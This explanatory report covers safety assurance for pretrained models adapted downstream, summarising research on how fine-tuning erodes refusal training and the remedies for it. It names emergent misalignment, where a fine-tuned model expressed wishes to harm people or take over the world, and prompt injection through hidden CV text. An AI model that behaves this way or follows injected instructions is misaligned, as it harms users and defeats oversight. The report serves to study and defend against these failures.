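# Assurance and safety requirements when one pretrained AI model is adapted to many applications

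## How one pretrained model comes to serve many applications

A small number of companies train large, general-purpose AI models, called base models, and far more organisations adapt them to particular jobs, such as drafting clinical letters or screening job applications. This arrangement splits up knowledge that safety work needs in one place, because the company that trained a base model seldom knows all its uses, and the organisations that adapt it know their own uses but did not train it.

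A base model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then train the model further, rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not, and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. An organisation that reuses a model usually receives it after this later stage, so for its purposes the base model includes any safety training, although the *International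 AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for the product of pre-training.

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the now common term "foundation model" for a model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that such a model is unfinished. By 2021 almost every leading language-processing system was adapted from one of a few models, such as BERT. Improving one of those models could benefit every system built on it, but Bommasani and colleagues warned that "any flaws in the model are blindly inherited by all adapted models". This worry underlies most later work on the subject.

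That argument rested on structure more than measurement, and it came with a qualification. A model that can produce toxic text may be tolerable if the product built on it includes suitable precautions, so an inherited flaw does not always lead to harm. A follow-up paper, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), found that sharing training data appeared to make outcomes more alike across systems. It warned of "unprecedented systemic failures" if a whole field came to build on one or a few models.

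Reuse has since grown greatly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and traced which models descend from which. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 descend from two of those eighteen. A defect introduced in either of those two could spread to many later models even if IBM's original lacked it.

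The largest families are far bigger. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day, as quoted by Constellation Research. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba's own count is above 300,000.

### Forms of adaptation

Adaptation is any step that fits a base model to a use. The simplest form is prompting, in which someone writes instructions in ordinary language and software sends them to the model along with each user's input. Prompting does not change the model's weights. Bommasani and colleagues described how GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, could take on a new task from a written description alone, an ability its makers had neither trained for nor expected. Anyone who has the prompt can read all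 of it but cannot tell from it how the model will respond, and small changes of wording can matter.

In retrieval, software searches a chosen collection, such as a hospital's treatment guidelines, and inserts the most relevant passages into the prompt. Again, the model's weights do not change. The organisation that runs the collection can inspect it and log which passages the model received before a given answer. If the answer is wrong, the organisation can at least tell whether the source was wrong or the model misread it.

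Fine-tuning goes further by continuing the model's training on a smaller dataset. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. For instance, a developer might train a general model on a large set of radiological images to improve its performance in radiology. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The organisation that does the fine-tuning can examine the training examples it used. If it also holds the weights, it can compare their values before and after fine-tuning, but billions of small numerical differences do not show which behaviours have changed, so it has to test the model to find out.

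Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. A layer of the network stores its weights as a matrix W, a grid of numbers. The developer adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The developer can store this addition, often called an adapter, as a separate file and remove it to recover the original model exactly. An adapter is easier to track than a full fine-tune, but even a small one can have a large effect on behaviour.

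The last form is connecting the model to tools, using software that lets its output trigger a web search, a database query or an email. The weights need not change, although some developers also train the model to use a particular tool. A wrong output can now cause a wrong action. The organisation that connects the tools sets their permissions and can keep a record of each call. Many products combine several of these forms, for example a fine-tuned model with a long prompt and a document search.

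The way the original developer releases the model also affects how much anyone can inspect. Some developers publish the weights for download. An adapter can then run the model on its own machines, alter it freely and keep a fixed copy indefinitely, while the original developer cannot see what happens to that copy or recall it. Other developers keep the weights private and offer access through an application programming interface (API), an online connection that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Some also let customers fine-tune through the API, but these customers supply the examples and never see the resulting weights. Williams and colleagues suggest that an adapter with the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own changes. However, published weights often come without the training data.

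### Models, systems and the organisations behind them

People who use an AI product almost never interact with a model alone. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble to the European Union's main AI law, makes the same distinction, describing models as essential components that become systems only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed in *Under the radar?* (2024) that organisations building on a model often receive a "filtered" version, with added components that allow or block certain interactions. This makes the distinction less clear in practice, because what looks to these organisations like the model is already partly a system.

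Confusing a model with the system built around it can undermine safety evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a safety case from Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The reviewers could not establish whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and protective filters, so readers cannot tell what the evidence covers. A model that is harmless on its own may be dangerous with access to a payment system, and filters may make a troublesome model acceptable.

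Three roles recur in this subject. The upstream developer trains and releases the base model. A downstream developer adapts someone else's base model or builds a product on it. The deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses the finished system in its own work. Article 3 of the EU AI Act describes this as using a system "under its authority". The Act's category of provider, which carries the heaviest legal duties, does not match any one of these roles. A single organisation can fill more than one role. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own wards is both a downstream developer and a deployer.

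Downstream developers are numerous and range from individuals to multinational companies. Williams and colleagues note that the number of client organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023.

### What safety engineering takes for granted

Safety engineers begin by identifying hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm in the setting where a system is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dose rate. Engineers work backwards from the hazard to the failures that could produce it, down to basic faults such as a sticking valve. They then write safety requirements, which are conditions the system must meet to keep the risk acceptable. One requirement for the pump might be that it stops and sounds an alarm when the measured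 flow differs from the prescribed rate. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence others can check, that the system meets these requirements.

Safety requirements depend on where the system is used. McDermid and colleagues compare the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

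When engineers buy in a component, its maker knows roughly what it is for, and they receive a specification of how it behaves and within what limits. Makers sometimes design for unknown buyers. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, allows a "safety element out of context", a part that its maker analyses apart from any particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on such a case, report that this was difficult even for a flat electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors at the rear only, and analysing all the possibilities was harder than analysing one actual design. Even so, the motor has only a few plausible arrangements in a car, whereas a language model accepts any text as input.

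Bommasani and colleagues described base models as intermediate objects that another organisation may adapt for "unforeseen purposes", so the upstream developer cannot list the hazards. They wanted developers to publish test results, as data sheets do for metals and plastics. Documentation often falls short of this. A third of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had no model card, the standard descriptive document, and half of the existing cards had fewer than about 240 words.

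Better documentation would help, but it would not be an engineering specification, because nobody can yet trace a large model's behaviour to its parts as an engineer traces a pump failure to a valve. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, whereas AI systems keep changing through fine-tuning, new data and wider access to tools. The downstream developer may weaken a safeguard without knowing it was there, and the upstream developer is unlikely to foresee every modification. McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional methods have been adapted to large changes before, including composite materials in aircraft, though adapting them to AI fast enough is proving hard.

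### Two applications of one model

Two hypothetical products start from the same base model. The model's developer publishes the weights for download and also sells access through an API.

The first is a tool that drafts discharge summaries. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of the diagnosis, the treatment and the medicines to continue, mainly for the patient's family doctor. A software company downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model on past summaries and installs the result on a hospital's own servers. The tool drafts a summary from the patient's record, and a hospital doctor corrects and signs it. The company is the downstream developer, the hospital is the deployer, and the upstream developer may never learn that the tool exists.

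The second is a ranking tool for job applications. Another company writes a prompt with a job description and scoring instructions. For each applicant, its software sends the CV through the API and receives a score with a short written reason. An employer, the deployer, sees the applicants in order of score, and its recruiters rarely read far down the list. The company that built the tool has no access to the weights and depends on the upstream developer to keep the model behind the API unchanged or to warn of changes.

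Suppose the model invents a fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers could make this failure rarer, but not rare enough for many high-stakes settings. In the discharge tool, the draft lists a blood thinner that the patient never took. The hazard is that the next doctor will act on the false entry, and the patient could bleed. The doctor who signs the draft has the patient's record and may catch the error, unless a long run of accurate drafts has made checking seem pointless. In the ranking tool, the written reason is that an applicant lacks a licence that the CV plainly lists. The hazard is that a qualified person drops below the point where recruiters stop reading. The harm is a lost job rather than an injury, but no one is likely to notice it, especially not the applicant.

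The safety requirements therefore differ. The hospital might require that every medicine and dose in a draft match the prescribing record, and that the tool flag any that do not. The employer might require that each reason include a quotation of the CV line it relies on, and that recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications. If the upstream developer measured how often its model invents facts, both downstream developers would want the number, but neither could learn from it how often the invented fact is a dose or a licence, or whether anyone would catch it in time.

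## How fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training

When a downstream developer fine-tunes a model, the weights change, and the upstream developer's test results may no longer hold. The best-studied example concerns refusals. Before release, developers train a model to refuse requests for things such as malware and fraud schemes, and researchers call a model with this training "aligned". Fine-tuning can undo part of this training even when the new data has nothing to do with safety, and the downstream developer may not intend or notice the change.

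Of the two hypothetical products, this affects only the discharge-summary tool, since the maker of the ranking tool does no fine-tuning. A tool that drafts clinical letters has more important safety requirements than refusing to write malware, but refusals are easy to count. If fine-tuning has removed them, the hospital has less reason to rely on any other behaviour that the upstream developer trained in and measured.

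### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured the effect on two aligned models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API. Llama-2-7b-Chat is a Meta model with seven billion parameters and downloadable weights. For both models they used training data from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. For Llama they also used LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images. Each run made one pass through the data, and the Llama runs followed the officially recommended settings.

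Before and after training, the researchers sent each model requests that providers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that received a 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
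| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. Those instructions were the same before and after fine-tuning, so they cannot explain the change.

The loss of safety depended on the fine-tuning settings. It was generally worse with higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, and with smaller batches, which base each change on fewer examples. Extra passes through the data did not always add to the harm. Refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so an average across categories can hide weakened refusals in the one that matters most to a given product.

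### Why later results differ

Both of those models are now old, and safety training has changed since. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with as few as 100 Alpaca examples and five passes through them. They compared full fine-tuning with the low-rank kind. They also tracked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. These are the results for Llama:

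| Training | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Low-rank, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Low-rank, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

A loss of nearly 14 points on MMLU is substantial, though Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild beside the loss of safety. After 5,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned model did little better than guessing on the four-option questions, and no product team would ship it. The low-rank run on 5,000 examples is more worrying in practice, because the model lost only about three points of general knowledge, which a developer might well accept, but answered 45% of the harmful requests. Qwen answered only 9% after the same fine-tuning.

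Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found by contrast that fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data barely changed how their models responded to harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models of three to eight billion parameters on examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. They then tested the models on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, scoring responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The average harmfulness scores after training were between 1.00 and 1.13.

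Average harmfulness rose to between 2.08 and 2.82 when they trained on harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. An automated content filter flagged none of these examples. The retrained Llama model refused everyday requests about as often as before, 3.5% of the time against 3.0%, so routine use would not have exposed the problem. Harmfulness also increased with the share of training requests that the model had originally refused. Across four matched sets of examples with identical answers, the score rose from 1.07 for the set with 6% refused to 2.03 for the set with 88% refused.

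Differences in how far training moved the weights probably explain much of the disagreement over ordinary data. Wang, Hu and colleagues found no harm using low-rank updates and a modest amount of data, and neither did Guo and colleagues in their own low-rank run on 100 examples. The loss of safety returns with more training. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made ten passes over 5,000 ordinary examples with low-rank updates, and safety declined in all three models tested.

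The result about refused requests matters because an organisation may fine-tune a model to stop unwanted refusals. For example, if the base model declines to summarise notes about overdoses, the company behind the discharge tool might train it on summaries of such cases. Those examples would be harmless and clinically necessary, but they would resemble the data that weakened the model's safety training. Wang, Hu and colleagues did not test clinical records, so their work does not show how large the risk would be.

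Experiments on Alpaca are also a poor guide to the fine-tuned models that people publish. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited 12 public derivatives of two small model families on 15 benchmarks, converting every result to a scale from 0 to 100. Eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B averaged 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's own aligned version. One of the eight had never had safety training, and excluding that model reduces the average drop to about three points. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B averaged 0.7 points higher on safety but scored 20 points lower on accepting harmless requests. General ability fell by more than nine points in both groups.

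These averages are rough because the panel included some models that their makers had deliberately made unsafe, and the three AI judges that labelled the answers agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of items. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, also found uneven effects. Safety was weakened in specialised models for code and mathematics, while a medical model, MedGemma, stayed well aligned. MedGemma's result shows that fine-tuning does not inevitably weaken safety, but a hospital cannot infer from it that its own medical fine-tune is safe, so it has to test the adapted model itself.

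### Three explanations

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first words of an answer, the updates that teach a new task may overlap with those that undo refusals, or fine-tuning may erase what the model learned in safety training.

The opening-words explanation is that safety training can succeed on most tests by changing little more than the opening of an answer. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. An answer to a harmful request will therefore most likely continue as a refusal if it opens with "I'm sorry", and as help if it opens with "Sure, here is". Gan and colleagues credit this explanation to a 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues. Most answers in Alpaca and Dolly give help from the first words, so training on these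 datasets could make such openings more likely after any request, including a harmful one.

Guo and colleagues' results fit this well. They took models that no longer reliably refused harmful requests and forced each answer to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. In one model, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. In another, which had received much more safety training beforehand, it fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. A short opening phrase cannot teach a model which requests are dangerous, so the models must still have had the information needed to refuse. But the first model still answered about a third of the requests, so more than the opening of its answers had changed.

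The overlap explanation concerns the weights. One can picture a model's weights as a single point in a space with billions of dimensions, and training as a movement of that point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. The displacement of each copy from the starting weights gave them a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. As a check, they moved the original weights along each direction by varying amounts, and the model became less safe along one and safer along the other. They then fine-tuned the original on harmless data. After each step *t* they measured how far the weights θ had moved along a direction *V*:

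p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

In all three models and on both datasets, the weights moved steadily further along the danger direction, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or slightly negative. The models' behaviour did not change at the same pace. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, its weights moved quickly at first, from 0 to about 6 along the danger direction, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4, so a developer who checked early in the run would have found little wrong. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1.

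This may not be the cause, because a copy trained on harmful answers also learns ordinary things that harmless data teaches too, such as answering directly and in a certain format. Wang, Hu and colleagues measured how closely weight updates aligned early in training, in one type of matrix, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Compared with updates from one harmful dataset, updates from ordinary data scored 0.29 and updates from the data that weakened refusals scored 0.30, but only the latter data did notable damage. Overlap with harmful training is therefore common and does not by itself predict weaker refusals.

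Some earlier researchers held that a few unusual examples do most of the harm because their updates conflict directly with the model's training to refuse. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The model still answered 53% or 67% of harmful requests, depending on how they measured conflict, compared with 76% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. In one version with extra safety training, the low-conflict examples chosen by one method did more harm than random ones. Conflict can therefore make fine-tuning more harmful to refusal, but it isn't necessary for the harm to occur.

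The oldest of the three explanations is forgetting. Neural networks tend to lose skills that new training does not exercise, and harmless datasets contain few refusals. But forgetting alone does not fit what Guo and colleagues found after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Refusals collapsed much further than general knowledge, when forgetting should have weakened both together. Restoring a forgotten skill should also take substantial retraining, but ten examples of proper refusals brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero. Inside the damaged model, the signal for refusal still built up from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance overtook it. After 5,000 examples, general-knowledge scores had also fallen heavily, and Guo and colleagues accept that forgetting plays a part at that scale.

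They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests mostly intact but disrupts the late stage of processing that turns recognition into refusal. They found that refusals became about 11 times more sensitive to small weight changes in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. They also found that copying the last layer's activity from the undamaged model into the damaged one, at the point where it chooses its first token, restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This second result is weaker evidence than the quick recovery and the forced openings, because the last layer feeds directly into the choice of token, so copying its activity would carry over almost any difference between the two models.

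The opening-words and overlap accounts can both be true, since the first concerns where in a response the behaviour changes and the second concerns how the weights change to produce it. Developers cannot use either account to predict how much a particular dataset will weaken a model's safety training. Most of the experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and the largest models may behave differently.

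### Emergent misalignment

Besides removing a model's refusals, fine-tuning can make it behave badly even when no one asks for anything harmful. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. When asked about other things, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, while models trained on secure code did not.

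*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) examines how common this is. It points out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein also wrote 240 unfinished sentences on themes such as deception, violence and power-seeking, without inviting a harmful ending in any of them. One begins with a person betraying the speaker's trust. A version of the model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while a version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

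They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on both insecure and secure code. They trained each model twice, with different random starting conditions. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning on code in general. The effect recurred in GPT-4o, but among the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both runs. Three more showed it in one run. Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally affected more.

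Stopping fine-tuning early can avoid significant misalignment while keeping most of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model throughout training and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. Among the seven affected runs, that copy had learned 93% of the task on average. Stopping there kept at least 90% of task performance in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. OpenAI doesn't give customers access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so for that model they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

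These figures come from training models to write insecure code, so they measure how well a model can learn a harmful skill before it becomes misaligned more broadly. It is less certain that a developer with a legitimate task would find the same gap. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on a second subject, reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same test. Misalignment appeared early, and stopping training before it appeared never preserved 90% of the task performance. They attribute this to the similarity between the training, which taught disregard for patients, and the test, which covered harm to people. Some overlap of this kind is to be expected, but it makes early stopping least useful when the problem is bad clinical data.

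A company can train a model on flawed data by accident. Insecure code usually runs normally, and a firm that trains a coding assistant on its own old software will include some. Old discharge summaries also contain errors. However, the code and medical datasets in these experiments were deliberately flawed, and occasional mistakes among thousands of sound records may have a much smaller effect.

The form of the test also matters. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B, a Google model that accepts images, on photographs of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. Because this data was harmful, the experiment concerns emergent misalignment and not harmless fine-tuning. They then asked it unrelated questions, some with everyday photographs and some in text alone, and a second model scored the worst of three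 answers to each question from 0 to 100.

The average score was 1.2 on text and 39.1 on images with a small low-rank addition, and 41.2 and 70.7 with a larger one. A text-only test would have shown almost no problem with the first model. The study covers a single small model, but any developer that fine-tunes on images, such as X-rays, has reason to include images in its safety tests.

### Remedies and what they cost

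Anyone who holds a model's weights can strip out its safeguards on purpose, so what follows helps only developers who want to keep them.

The simplest remedy is to mix safety data, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, into the training set. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 safety examples added, the rate rose only to 21.8%. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000. Mixing therefore prevented less than half of the increase, and quadrupling the safety data from 250 examples brought no further gain. The comparison did not measure whether the added refusals made the model less helpful. Qi and colleagues suggest that a company selling fine-tuning through an API could add safety data to every customer's run by default.

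Filtering the training data is difficult because content filters look for harmful text, and the examples at issue contain none. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead score each example by how far one training step on it would push the model's weights towards danger, minus how far it would push them towards safety. They ranked the examples in each dataset by score and trained separate models on groups of 1,000, from the riskiest to the safest. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the Dolly dataset, the model trained on the riskiest group gave unsafe answers to 71% of harmful questions, compared with 2.6% for the model trained on the safest group. Scores from this eight-billion-parameter model also ranked the data correctly for a 32-billion-parameter model, which reduces the computing power the method needs.

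That is a large effect for a change in data alone. However, the main comparison scored only safety, so it does not show what a developer loses by dropping the risky examples. If the risky records in a hospital's data were those on overdoses or self-harm, removing them would make the tool worse on the topics where accuracy matters most. A reviewer would need to check what the filter removed before accepting the result.

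Constraining the fine-tuning update is another option, and the evidence for it is fairly strong. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, low-rank fine-tuning on 100 examples prevented the loss of safety and left MMLU scores almost unchanged. With 5,000 examples the protection weakened, especially for Llama. They also tried a training method that steers towards weights where small changes have little effect, but it helped much less. After 100 examples, Llama still answered 63% of harmful requests and had lost nine points on MMLU.

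A lower learning rate may limit the damage to safety training as much as a low-rank update does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on a Qwen model at a tenth of the learning rate that Guo and colleagues used. Even after training on the riskiest 1,000 examples, the model gave unsafe answers only 10.7% of the time. The models and test questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the warning about learning rates in the 2023 work. Smaller updates can also teach less of the intended task. Schreiber and Goldstein provide the clearest measurement of this loss, finding that early stopping retained between 75% and 100% of task performance, though their task was unusual.

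A developer can also repair a model after fine-tuning it. Guo and colleagues brought harmful answers back to zero with only ten examples of refusals after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Llama's MMLU score rose slightly in all four reported cases, but its score on a reading test fell by more than ten points in one of them. Both tests consist of questions with factual or short answers, so they would not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Repair was much less complete for Gulati and Raval's misaligned image model. Training on about 2,000 harmless examples from another subject lowered its score from 70.7 to 40.8, and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran lowered the score to 50.4 at best.

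Han and Takahashi's adapter requires no retraining, so it suits an organisation that has downloaded a fine-tuned model and doesn't know how it was trained. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the aligned original model and use the average difference in its internal activity between the two sets as a safety direction. From this they build a small file of weight changes that strengthens the model's response along that direction. The same file works on any model derived from that original, and the user can remove it.

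They compared it with two earlier patches on the eight Llama derivatives. RESTA adds a larger correction to the weights, and SafetyLock adjusts the model's activity as it runs. The figures are average changes in points relative to the unpatched models, and higher is better in every column.

| Patch | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
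|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 |

The zero for general ability is weak reassurance, because Meta's aligned version scored only 16.9 out of 100 on that measure, which left the derivatives' scores little room to fall. On derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the adapter raised scores on harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered scores for accepting harmless ones by 7.6 and for general ability by 2.5. Three of the small Llama derivatives did worse overall. Han and Takahashi also found that relying on one of their AI judges alone could turn an average safety gain into a loss, so differences of two or three points between patches mean little. The increase in refusals of harmless requests is the firmer finding. In a clinical tool, such refusals also affect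 safety, because a doctor whose software won't draft a summary has to write it in a hurry.

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and use a second, well-aligned model to guide the first as it writes. Gan and colleagues used four general-purpose models to guide the word choices of Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics that answered 79.0% of test questions correctly on its own. Accuracy fell to about 76% with three of the guides and to 27.7% with the fourth, Qwen3-8B. In 85% of the wrong answers, the correct number appeared in the text, but that guide had kept Mathstral writing past the point where it would have stopped, and the scoring used a later number.

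How often a guide overrode Mathstral's stopping point did not predict how much accuracy was lost. Llama-3.1-8B did so almost as often as Qwen3-8B, but accuracy fell by only three points. Gan and colleagues' own method transfers a safety direction from the guide's internal activity and leaves the decision to stop with the specialised model. They report that it improves safety by up to 22.2% and preserves the specialised skills. A developer that uses either kind of guide still needs to measure the tool's accuracy again with the exact pair of models it will run.

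## Safety questions that recur in every application of the same model

A pretrained model has weaknesses of its own, even if careful adaptation leaves its safety training intact. Seven questions come up in almost every application: whether the model invents facts, whether it works less well for some groups of people, how much its answers depend on wording, whether it follows instructions hidden in documents, whether it reveals its training data, what that data contained and whether anyone tampered with it, and whether anyone can explain an output. Applications that share a model may also fail together, which matters even when each one seldom fails.

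### Invented facts, wording and hidden instructions

Language models produce likely text, which may be false, and every application inherits this tendency. The downstream developer can reduce it by retrieving the right documents, and can catch some errors by checking the output against a record. The developer can check a medicine or a licence this way, but has no record for checking a judgement from the ranking tool, such as "limited leadership experience".

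Asking a model factual questions is a weak test of whether it will use those facts. In experiments on false statements about capital cities, *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) found that models could answer a factual question correctly and still make the wrong decision when it depended on that fact. A tool that drafts discharge letters might likewise name a drug interaction when asked but leave the warning out of the letter.

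Models are also sensitive to wording. A model may prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with 10% mortality, although the two are equivalent. To investigate where such effects come from, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two general instruction datasets, with three runs per combination. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question.

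Models with the same pre-training resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean tighter groups, grouping by pre-training scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so individual models still varied a good deal. In a finer-grained comparison, an automatic method with no information about the models' origins sorted them by pre-training with two exceptions. The two original models differ in both design and data, so the experiment does not show which mattered.

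The upstream developer's later training also contributes to this sensitivity. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared five aligned models with their earlier, pretrained-only versions, using seven kinds of cue that can sway an answer, such as a user suggesting one. Four of the five pretrained-only versions changed their answers only about 0.2% to 4% as often as the aligned versions did. A downstream developer inherits the sensitivity whichever training stage produced it. The developer can fix the wording of its own prompt and test the same case in several phrasings, but it cannot control how applicants write their CVs or how doctors write their notes.

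Someone may also deliberately hide instructions in the model's input, which is known as prompt injection. The ranking company's instructions and the applicant's CV reach the model as one stream of text, and the model may treat a sentence in the CV as an instruction. An applicant could ask for a high score in white type that a recruiter would never see. Upstream developers train models to give priority to the company's instructions, but this doesn't always work. The downstream developer can strip invisible text and limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds. A tool that only returns a score can do less damage than one that also sends emails. Fewer outsiders can write text that reaches the discharge tool, although patients' files do include letters from outside the hospital.

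### Uneven performance across groups

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's gender stereotypes survive when a developer adapts it by prompting. The researchers tested four models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to choose which occupation the pronoun refers to, and in half the sentences either answer is possible. For each occupation, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose it for "he" than for "she", first from the probabilities the model gave to each answer as a continuation of the text, and then with a multiple-choice prompt.

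Results before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models, so an occupation that leaned male before prompting nearly always leaned male afterwards. The size of the bias could still change. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the average gap fell from 22% to about 10% with a plain prompt.

Sivakumar and colleagues then tried to remove the bias with better prompts. In one method, they asked the question with neutral placeholders before restoring the original words. In another, they told the model the reverse of the stereotype, such as that all flute players are men. The table gives the correlation with each model's original bias.

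| Model | Plain prompt | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Placeholders worked well only on Llama 3 8B, where they cut the average gap from 28% to 6%. A negative correlation means that the model is now biased in the opposite direction, which is also unfair. The company that makes the ranking tool can only prompt its model, so it cannot assume that a fix published for one model will work on another.

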